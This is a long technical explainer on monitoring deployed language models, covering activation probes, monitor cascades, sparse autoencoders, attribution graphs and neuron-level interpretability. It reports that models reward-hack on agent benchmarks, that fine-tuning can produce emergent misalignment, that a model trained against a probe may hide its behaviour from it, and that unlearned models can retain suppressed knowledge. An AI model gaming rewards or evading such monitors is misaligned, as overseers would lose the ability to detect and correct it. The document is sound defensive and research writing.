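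A document has one label but many tokens, so the staff need a rule for combining the token scores. The simplest is to average *w*·*h* + *b* over all the tokens and apply the sigmoid to the average. The staff then use documents they kept out of the fitting to choose a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) set the thresholds so that each classifier they compared would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The insurer could likewise use its ordinary post to find the score that only one harmless document in a thousand exceeds.

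### Why it costs so little

The language model has to compute its activations anyway in order to answer, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each number it uses. Cunningham and colleagues work this out for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, and a probe that uses all of its layers at once:

2 × 46 layers × 4,096 numbers ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate monitor has to process the text from scratch. Even a small one with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. A separate model as capable as the one it monitors could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Because the probe needs so little computation, a host can score every token of every exchange and run dozens of probes for different properties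 at once.

### One harmful exchange in ten thousand

Cheapness matters because harmful exchanges are rare, and rarity makes even an accurate monitor produce mostly false alarms. Take a service with 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful exchanges and 999,900 harmless ones. A probe with a recall of 90% (recall is another name for the true positive rate) and a false positive rate of 0.1% then gives

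true alarms: 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alarms: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

precision: 90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

The probe's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is about one in twelve here, even though it flags only 0.1% of harmless exchanges.

The usual remedy is a cascade, in which a cheap monitor screens everything and a costly one examines only what the first has flagged. The second check might be a language model that compares the exchange with a written policy. If it keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, the day looks like this:

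| | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | about 1,000 | about 8% |
| Probe, then second check | about 86 | about 10 | about 90% |

The costly model now processes about 0.1% of the traffic, but the service misses a few more harmful exchanges. The probe missed ten, the second check discards another four or five, and no later stage can recover them.

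The 1% is the doubtful assumption, because a deployer must measure it on exchanges that have already misled the probe, and these are harder than average. If the second check makes many of the same mistakes and keeps 10% of the false alarms, about 100 remain and precision falls to 46%. It therefore helps if the two monitors err on different texts. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The scores of a probe and a separate small classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers.

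At the same rates, the insurer's 20,000 documents a day would produce about 20 false alarms and two true ones, few enough for one employee to check by hand.

### Anthropic's cascade

In a cascade, a false alarm at the first stage costs only a second look, so the first stage can afford to raise many. Anthropic's system, which guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, takes advantage of this. A probe scores each exchange while the model is still writing its answer. Above a threshold, the system passes the exchange to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and combines the two raw scores (the values before the sigmoid):

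*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Per million exchanges, that is 55,000 escalations and 500 flags. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful, as in the example above, at most 100 of those 500 flags could be correct. The real share may be higher or lower. A deployer can tolerate low precision when a false alarm means one unhelpful reply, but needs much higher precision before accusing a customer of fraud.

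Scoring an unfinished answer also complicates the training. The labels describe whole exchanges, and two exchanges can open with the same harmless words before one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary fitting would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the shared opening, because half of the examples that begin this way carry the label 1. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the penalty at each token *t* by

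exp(*z*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ)

where *z*ₜ is the probe's current raw score at that token and *s* runs over all the tokens in the exchange. A token with a raw score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a raw score of −3, and the harmless opening hardly matters. They also averaged the raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. Each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together reduced it most.

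The main gain was in cost. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first system of this kind, which used separate models to check inputs and outputs, added 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The new system costs about a fortieth as much as running one separate classifier on every exchange, and about an eighth as much as a cascade of two separate classifiers. The improvement in refusals is less clear than the comparison with the 2025 system suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also list the two intermediate designs, which had no probe and refused 0.038% and 0.036% of real traffic, slightly less than the final system's 0.050%. In another of their tests, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

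Paid testers spent roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to break the final system and found one serious vulnerability. The rate was 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for the cascade without a probe. At the cascade's rate, testers would be expected to find 1.7 vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts, so finding one is hardly evidence of better protection. It does suggest that Anthropic gave up little protection when it cut the cost to an eighth.

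### When the text is much longer than the training examples

DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds of text, including very long prompts made by surrounding a request with whole code repositories. The harmless prompts in the long-prompt test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

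| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| DeepMind's selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe fitted on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
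| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging causes the collapse in the first row. Suppose a harmful request takes up 300 of 900,000 tokens. If each of its tokens has a raw score of 10 and every other token has a score of −1, the average is −0.996. Without the request, the average would be −1, and no usable threshold separates the two. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, which helps a little, but hundreds of thousands of small weights can still outweigh a few large ones.

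Taking the highest score instead of the average solves that problem but causes false alarms on long prompts. A harmless prompt with 900,000 tokens has 900,000 chances to contain one that happens to score high, and this version flagged 44% of such prompts. The probe that DeepMind selected computes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. This helps separate harmful requests, which usually run longer than ten tokens, from chance high scores, which usually don't. Training a probe directly on long prompts worked as well, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted into the processors' memory.

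The insurer could easily make the same mistake by fitting an averaging probe on single invoices and then applying it to 300-page claim files. One line of white text on page 212 would barely change the score, and the tests on single invoices would not have revealed this problem.

The selected probe also had trouble when a user's harmful aim emerged only over several turns of conversation, missing 26% of attacks where Flash missed 14%. On short, legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, the probe wrongly flagged 7% and Flash 14%. Kramár and colleagues combined all the tests into one weighted error rate, which counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe scored 2.6% and Flash 2.0%. The researchers call their best probes comparable to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, which seems fair, but in places they go further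 and claim that probes beat the language models. A cascade that passed the uncertain 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, but the error bars are wide and overlap.

This work informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. However, the error rates come from test sets, and the experiments covered only users' messages, not the model's replies.

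### Monitoring the model's own conduct

A careful reader could in principle recognise a dangerous request from its text. It is harder to detect something the model itself does, especially when its written reasoning omits it. The interpretability company Goodfire has tried to detect reward hacking, which means getting a good score on a task through a shortcut that the task's designers did not want. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports such behaviour in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) at three common benchmarks for agents. The definition is broad enough to include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory, so 96% does not mean that a model sabotages nearly every job.

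Goodfire found its signal without the fitting procedure described above. It took simple synthetic examples of code and subtracted one average from another:

*w* = average *h* over hacking examples − average *h* over honest examples

To find out what this direction represents, the researchers searched ordinary internet text for passages that scored high on it. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well in speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. Neither passage is code, which is good evidence that the direction represents the general idea of gaming a measure rather than a quirk of the synthetic programs.

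But those passages score high even though they only discuss cheating. A monitor based on this direction alone might therefore react when an insurer's model processes an investigator's report on fraud, so the insurer would have to include such reports among its harmless examples.

Goodfire also claims that its probes catch reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors miss, and that they work well beyond the examples used to build them. If this is true, probes would replace some of the monitoring OpenAI is losing as its models write out less of their reasoning. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

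Goodfire also benefits from a high base rate here. If half of all attempts involve hacking, a probe with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate still has a precision of 90%. On the service with one harmful exchange in ten thousand, the same probe would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day. It could therefore be very useful to a developer searching training runs for broken tasks but useless to a deployer looking for a rare act.

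In November 2026 Goodfire went further and used a probe's signal in training, penalising a model when the probe detected cheating. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reports that Goodfire has tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. A developer who does this should keep a separate monitor that is not used in training, because the model may learn to produce the same behaviour with activations the probe no longer detects.

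### Rakuten's second model

The clearest case outside the frontier developers is Rakuten, a Japanese technology company that wanted to remove personal data from messages before its AI agent processed them. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes how the two companies ran a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a "sidecar" beside the model that answers customers, instead of putting probes on that model. The software cuts each message into chunks of up to 128 tokens and runs them through Llama. A classifier then marks each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. Rakuten chose a version of the classifier that uses features from a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations.

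Rakuten could not use its customers' data for training, so the researchers trained the classifier on invented messages in English and Japanese and tested it on real ones. The classifier's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 96%. The same Llama model scored 51% when prompted to find the personal data itself, so its activations evidently contained information that prompting did not bring out. Prompted frontier models of 2025 came close to the classifier's score, but GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 cost 500 times as much.

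The researchers also fine-tuned DeBERTa, an ordinary text classifier much smaller than Llama. It did as well as the probe when they counted only exact matches and better when they counted partial ones. The probe therefore has no accuracy advantage in this task, but Goodfire argues that once the sidecar is running, a company can add a probe for another kind of data at almost no cost and without disturbing the existing ones.

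An API customer could copy this arrangement, because the sidecar needs only the text, which the customer already has. The customer would get a content filter that needs little compute, but would learn nothing about why the model behind the API acts as it does, since every activation the probe uses comes from Llama.

### What a high score means

A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of training examples, which may not be what the labels were meant to capture. If all the insurer's documents with hidden instructions came from one gang that used the same scanning software, the probe might detect the software instead of the instructions. It would then do very well on a test set from the same source but miss hidden instructions from a gang that used different software.

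Even a probe without this fault shows only that information is present in the activations, and Barez and colleagues stress that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from that. A model can represent that an invoice looks forged and still pay it for unrelated reasons. Only an intervention, such as steering against *w*, could show whether the representation affects the decision. A correlation is enough for an alarm if it holds on live traffic, but it does not explain why the model refused a claim.

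A probe also misses anything its makers did not label. One trained to detect hidden instructions would not be expected to react when the agent splits a large payment into instalments. Booth makes a similar point about Goodfire's technique, which works only on the "thoughts" that researchers have already catalogued. A week without alarms is therefore evidence only about the labelled faults. People can also evade a probe deliberately, since attackers who adapt to a defence still often succeed.

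### After the model changes

The weights *w* are fitted to one version of one model. Anthropic used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 in its experiments and a different one on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its production system. The problem is less obvious when a company fine-tunes an open-weight model. The activation vectors keep the same length, so the old probe still runs without an error and returns scores between 0 and 1, but the activations it scores have shifted.

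If the shift raises the scores of harmless texts so that 0.5% of them pass the threshold instead of 0.1%, the service with a million exchanges a day will get 5,000 false alarms instead of 1,000, and its staff will notice. If the shift lowers the scores of harmful texts, the classifier will miss more of them, and the drop in alarms can look like a drop in harmful traffic.

The remedy is to test the probe on each new version of the model before release. The host keeps a set of labelled texts that it never uses for fitting, runs them through the new version, and checks whether recall or false positives have changed at the old threshold. If either has, it refits *w* and sets a new threshold. It should repeat the test after compressing the weights to save memory, which also alters the activations, and add fresh examples as its traffic changes. The labels are more valuable than the probe because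 they can be reused after every update.

### What a host of open weights would need

Labels are also the hardest part to get. Even 10,000 harmless documents are barely enough to check a false positive rate of 0.1%, because they should produce about ten false alarms, and chance alone could make that anything from about 4 to 17. With 100 harmful documents, a recall of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The insurer, which might see two hidden instructions a day, would need at least seven weeks to collect that many. It will probably have to write its own examples for fitting the classifier, as Rakuten did, and save the real ones for testing. It also needs harmless documents that look suspicious, such as a genuine invoice with "approved" stamped across it.

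The next requirement is software that exposes the activations. Companies usually run large models on inference servers, programs such as vLLM and SGLang that serve many requests at once. The optimisations that make these programs fast also make activations hard to record. Goodfire had to modify SGLang to record them from a frontier-scale model. At an unoptimised 100 tokens per second, recording activations for the 3 billion tokens it wanted would have taken about a year.

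A single probe needs far less. Twenty thousand documents of 1,000 tokens each make 20 million tokens, which take a little over two days to process even at that slow speed. At 8,000 two-byte numbers per token, the activations of one layer fill 320 gigabytes, and those of 80 layers fill about 26 terabytes. The storage required is a good reason to start with one middle layer, although Cunningham and colleagues got their best results from using every layer. For live monitoring, the modified server must compute *w*·*h* during each request and pass any alarm to a system that can hold a payment until a person or a second model has reviewed it.

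Before building any of this, the host should fine-tune a small text classifier on the same labels and compare it with the probe. If the property is visible in the text, as personal data is, the text classifier may do as well, and it will keep working when the main model changes because it doesn't depend on that model's weights. A probe is more likely to be worth maintaining when there is too much traffic for a second model to process, or when the insurer wants to detect something its agent does without writing it down.

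## What do features, neurons and circuits reveal about a model?

A probe detects only the property its makers labelled. Someone investigating why the claims agent split its payments may not know which property to label, and would rather start with a list of what the model represents. Neurons are the obvious units for such a list because each has a measurable activation and a fixed effect on the residual stream. But from about 2020 until recently, most interpretability researchers thought single neurons were hard to make sense of.

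### Why neurons looked unreadable

The best-known puzzle was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from the 2010s, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron with several apparently unrelated meanings polysemantic. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model for interpretability on a 14-point scale. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

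The leading explanation was superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction, a particular combination of activations across many neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that hold five concepts. The arithmetic is easier with three:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
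| Leaks | 1 | 0 |
| Payments | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Dates | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 goes negative for both payments and dates, so anyone who studied it alone would find two unrelated meanings. The two neurons together still distinguish all three concepts, as long as only one is present. If leaks and payments occur together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and it is harder to tell which concepts are present. Superposition therefore works only when most concepts are absent most of the time.

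Large models can represent many more concepts because their vectors are longer. Two random directions in a space of 8,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/√8,000, or 1%, so a vector of 8,000 numbers can hold far more than 8,000 concepts with little interference.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

If superposition is the problem, researchers need to recover the directions without knowing the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder does this with two small steps, an encoder and a decoder:

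*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

Here *x* is the model's activation vector. The encoder turns it into a much longer list *f*, with one number for each feature in the dictionary. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction, a column of *W*_d with length 1, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, *x̂*. Training adjusts both steps to reduce

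loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many features, and the number *λ* sets the balance between them.

Suppose the directions of the three concepts above are both the rows of *W*ₑ and the columns of *W*_d, the two *b* terms are zero, and *λ* is 0.1. A text about payments might produce *x* = (−1, 1.73). The encoder computes −1 for leaks, 2 for payments and −1 for dates, and ReLU leaves (0, 2, 0). The decoder returns 2 × (−0.5, 0.87), which matches *x* apart from rounding. The reconstruction error is zero, so the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

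When leaks and payments appear together, *x* = (0.5, 0.87). The encoder detects both concepts, but each at strength 0.5 instead of 1. The reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), half as long as it should be, and the loss is 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.35. Real sparse autoencoders also fail to reconstruct some of the activation.

In Anthropic's one-layer model, the method decomposed the activations of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and the median feature scored 12 out of 14 for interpretability. Eight months later, Anthropic (2024) reported results on Claude 3 Sonnet, which showed that the method was not limited to toy models.

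### Labels, and how steering tests them

Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and the tokens it makes more likely, then ask a language model what they have in common. They can check the label by giving it to another model and asking it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* describes automating this process for the open-weight model Llama-3-8B. The company got its best features for chat applications by training the autoencoder on a million chatbot conversations.

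A label that predicts when a feature is active may still be wrong about what the feature does. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, mentions features associated with deception, bomb-making and racism. A "deception" feature might help a model lie, or it might respond to any story about a con artist. If researchers suppress the feature by steering and the deception stops, that supports the label in a way that a list of passages that activate the feature cannot.

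Anthropic tested how hard it is to predict a feature's effect from its label. Its researchers collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature affected the model's answer when they steered against it. One group came from the prompt "What is the color of a sapphire?" Three features looked related to blue, judging by the words they promoted, but closer inspection showed that their connections to blue differed and that one was not specific to blue. An investigator who stops at the first plausible label can therefore easily pick the wrong feature.

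### From Dallas to Austin

Attribution graphs are meant to show how one active feature led to another on a single prompt, which a list of active features does not show. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

They first built a replacement model, in which a large set of features replaces the MLPs. These features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a network that reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts what the MLPs at that layer and later ones will add to it. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, reconstructs the activations it receives. Haiku's replacement model had 30 million features in total.

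The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add an error term at every layer and position:

MLP output = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + error

where *d*ᵢ is what feature *i* writes to that layer. They also fix the attention patterns at the values Haiku computed for the prompt. The replacement then gives exactly the same answer as Haiku, and each feature's input becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms.

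Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" receives a total input of 5.2: 3.0 from features for Texas, 1.2 from features for naming a capital, 0.6 from error terms and 0.4 from forty other features. Pruning the forty makes the graph readable and keeps 92% of the input. But 12% of the original input comes from the error terms, and nobody can say what concepts that part represents.

Haiku completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Together with features for naming a capital, these promoted "Austin". A weaker path ran directly from Dallas to Austin. To test the main path, the researchers replaced the Texas features in Haiku itself with features for California, and the answer became "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step, even though it never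 wrote that step down.

Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active at the line break. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successes, and they say that even these captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph also cannot explain why attention carried information from one position and not another. If the model refused a burst-pipe claim because attention carried nothing over from the plumber's report, the graph would not show that cause.

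Length is another obstacle. Anthropic said at the time that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words, but a claim file has about 5,000 tokens.

### Why simple probes often win

Features may not be the best tool when developers already know what they want to detect. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders with ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The probes worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt absent from training. Classifiers that used a single feature did worse even on the training examples. Those that combined many features could fit the training examples but did distinctly worse than the probes on new kinds of prompt. Training an autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, a step towards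 the change of programme it announced that December.

The result makes sense, because a probe can use any direction in the activations, while a classifier on features can use only what the autoencoder kept. It isn't universal, since Rakuten chose autoencoder features for its personal-data filter. Still, a deployer with labelled examples should try the ordinary probe first.

The autoencoder can lose a substantial amount of information. In 2024 OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When its researchers replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with roughly a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Anyone who studies only the features is therefore studying something closer to that weaker model than to GPT-4.

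The features researchers find also depend partly on the method. A larger dictionary may split one feature for leaks into burst pipes, damp walls and dripping taps. Absorption is a more serious problem. If the burst-pipe feature already captures the general idea of a leak, the sparsity penalty favours leaving the general feature off, so a "leak" feature can be inactive on exactly the claims where an investigator would expect it. Barez and colleagues also list dead features, which never activate, and duplicates among the method's faults.

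The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on chance. Researchers trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values, and found that just 30% of the features matched between runs. Other researchers trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, and got features that scored about as well on common interpretability measures as those from trained models. A high average score for feature labels therefore doesn't show that the features capture what the model learned.

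### When nobody knows what to look for

The design of the harmful-intent comparison favoured probes, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect. *i am the golden gate bridge*, by contrast, argues for Anthropic's method because developers train the dictionary only once per model, later searches take little extra work, and the results can be surprising.

OpenAI had such a surprise in June 2025 while studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated ways. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may give malicious advice about people's lives. The researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on bad code or on wrong advice in fields such as health. They ran a sparse autoencoder on the model before and after this training to find the features whose activity had risen most.

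Several features concerned personas, meaning kinds of character or voice. The researchers named the most influential one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it in the misaligned versions reduced their misbehaviour. Training those versions further on a few hundred good examples also largely restored normal behaviour.

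Someone building a probe for insecure code would have had no reason to label villains' speeches. The finding also suggests that the damage spreads because a model that has become more inclined to write like a villain will do so on other subjects too.

A simpler method might have partly worked. The researchers could have subtracted the average activations before training from the average afterwards, then searched ordinary text for passages that scored high on the difference, as Goodfire did with its reward-hacking direction. But that would have given a single direction that mixed toxic, sarcastic and other voices. The autoencoder separated these voices, so the researchers could test each one. Once they knew which feature mattered, they could have used a probe to monitor it instead.

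### The return to neurons

The problem that sparse autoencoders address, neurons that respond to unrelated things, may be smaller than researchers thought. Cammarata co-wrote a 2020 article that drew wide attention to a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. On 15 October 2026 he argued that researchers, himself included, had misread it, and that it detects V-shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The cases where it doesn't respond matter because a vague concept can be stretched to fit any list of things it does respond to.

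Cammarata blames ordinary design faults for much of the difficulty in interpreting InceptionV1. The researchers who first studied it could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He kept the model's size and training data the same but adopted architectural improvements that others had since developed to help deep layers learn, and he then found 99% to 100% of those neurons easy to interpret. He also revisited the one circuit that he and Chris Olah had published as an example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now finds that nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from those neurons, and he knows of no other published example.

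His alternative, recursive generalization, is that a neuron acquires related meanings as it develops. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the finished neuron might think it responded to two unrelated things. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron that responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to text in Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found that these were "pr" words too.

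For language models, the essay's main evidence is the preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which attributed one main job to about 90% of neuron poles and two related jobs to roughly another 7%. Cammarata did not yet understand 2% to 4%. He warns that the figures depend on what counts as one thing and on how far one looks into weak activations. He calls the whole essay a working hypothesis and describes its most ambitious claim, that neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, as "highly speculative".

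*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supplied more systematic evidence in November. Cammarata co-wrote it with colleagues at Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its neurons for each token, and switched off the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations at every step. The model's loss, the average of −ln *p* for the correct next token, rose by only 2.9%. If the loss had been 2.0, the typical probability of the correct token would have fallen from 13.5% to about 12.8%. On average, then, neurons have most of their effect when they are strongly active, although a weak activation could still matter in a rare case without changing the average much.

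The researchers then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe them in words. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers removed a neuron and inserted the simulated values, they reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed this way.

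The 95% comes from a fairly easy test, since most random passages have nothing to do with the concept. The paper's examples include a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. The description "Colorado" would do well against random text but miss the tornadoes. In a safety investigation, the rare second meaning might be the one that matters. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

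Researchers outside Goodfire have reached compatible results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation with as few active parts as sparse autoencoders do, and built a method for tracing circuits from them. Because an MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, researchers can trace neurons without a replacement model and the unexplained error that comes with one, though pruning small contributions can introduce some error.

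Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the Gospel writer John. The texts that activate the neuron seem unrelated, and an automatic description of them does not mention John, but the neuron's effect on the output is the same in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

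In their second post, neurons were about as good as trained methods for steering but usually worse than trained classifiers at detection. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, however. Like features, neurons are therefore useful to a host that has no labels yet, and they don't require training a dictionary first.

### What the critics dispute

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. thezvi similarly objects that the jump from 1.7% of neurons interpreted in 2023 to 90% in 2026 compares different models and standards. He also quotes an observer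 who noticed that OpenAI staff outside interpretability were the most excited, while researchers in the field were less enthusiastic.

The 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, an old model with 307,200 neurons, so a fairer comparison is with a newer result from the same model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. Sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the difference. Better tools and a looser standard can both explain it, but only better tools would be progress. Even so, the researchers who once saw almost nothing in these neurons clearly missed a great deal.

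Nanda's objection about completeness is harder to answer. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active, and separate descriptions of the two would not reveal this. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, which can form more than five trillion pairs. Even before counting pairs, the 2% to 4% of poles that Cammarata does not understand would number between 65,000 and 130,000.

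Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, because each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours can be doing. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by using their descriptions to predict the effect of switching off groups of neurons, then checking whether the predictions improve as they describe more of the network. Until somebody does this on a large model, the evidence supports using neurons as units of analysis, but not treating a catalogue of them as an explanation of what the model will do.

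### Models that only seemed to forget

The most useful result for a deployer concerns unlearning, a set of techniques meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model while preserving its other abilities. A company that hosts an open-weight model might choose an "unlearned" one for this reason. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public versions of models whose makers had tried to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks.

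On a standard test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, the models' accuracy fell towards the level of guessing, while their general performance held up. The researchers then compared the probabilities the models gave the text of each possible answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026).

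In the versions that did best on the standard test, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but stayed weak on other text. Their output was noise that drowned out the calculation of the answer. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. With several other techniques, the models seemed to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the end. The damage from these techniques also spread to unrelated text.

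Infobae notes that the study did not test whether any of these models could help someone carry out an attack, and did not cover Anthropic's commercial systems. But it is good evidence that a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge can come from interference rather than missing knowledge. Someone with the weights might be able to undo that interference. Shone and Dunlap suggest separating dangerous material from the rest during training, since removing it afterwards may be impossible without harming related knowledge.

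### What the tools cost

Developers rarely publish what these tools cost to build, but we can estimate it roughly. We assume that training takes six operations per weight per token, that a rented processor sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for $3 an hour, and that labelling one feature takes 2,000 language-model tokens at $1 per million.

| Tool | Example | Training | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
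| Small sparse autoencoder | One layer of an 8-billion-weight model, 65,000 features, 1 billion tokens | About $40 | About $130 |
| Large sparse autoencoder | One layer of a model with vectors of 8,000 numbers, 30 million features, 10 billion tokens | About $60,000 | About $60,000 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | All 80 layers of the same model, 30 million features in total, 10 billion tokens | About $1.2 million | About $60,000 |
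| Neurons | All 3.3 million poles of Qwen3-32B | None | About $6,600 |

The transcoder is expensive because each feature needs a separate output direction for every later layer, which brings the total to about 10 trillion weights. Failed runs and salaries would multiply all these figures, with salaries probably adding the most. Labeling neurons would also cost more if agents ran experiments instead of reading passages, about $160,000 at 50,000 tokens per pole.

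A frontier developer can afford any of these. If the insurer hosts an open-weight model, it could train the small autoencoder or, better, download one. Google DeepMind publishes sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models, and in 2025 Anthropic released software for drawing attribution graphs of small open-weight models. After fine-tuning its model, the insurer would have to recheck the reconstruction error before trusting a downloaded autoencoder.

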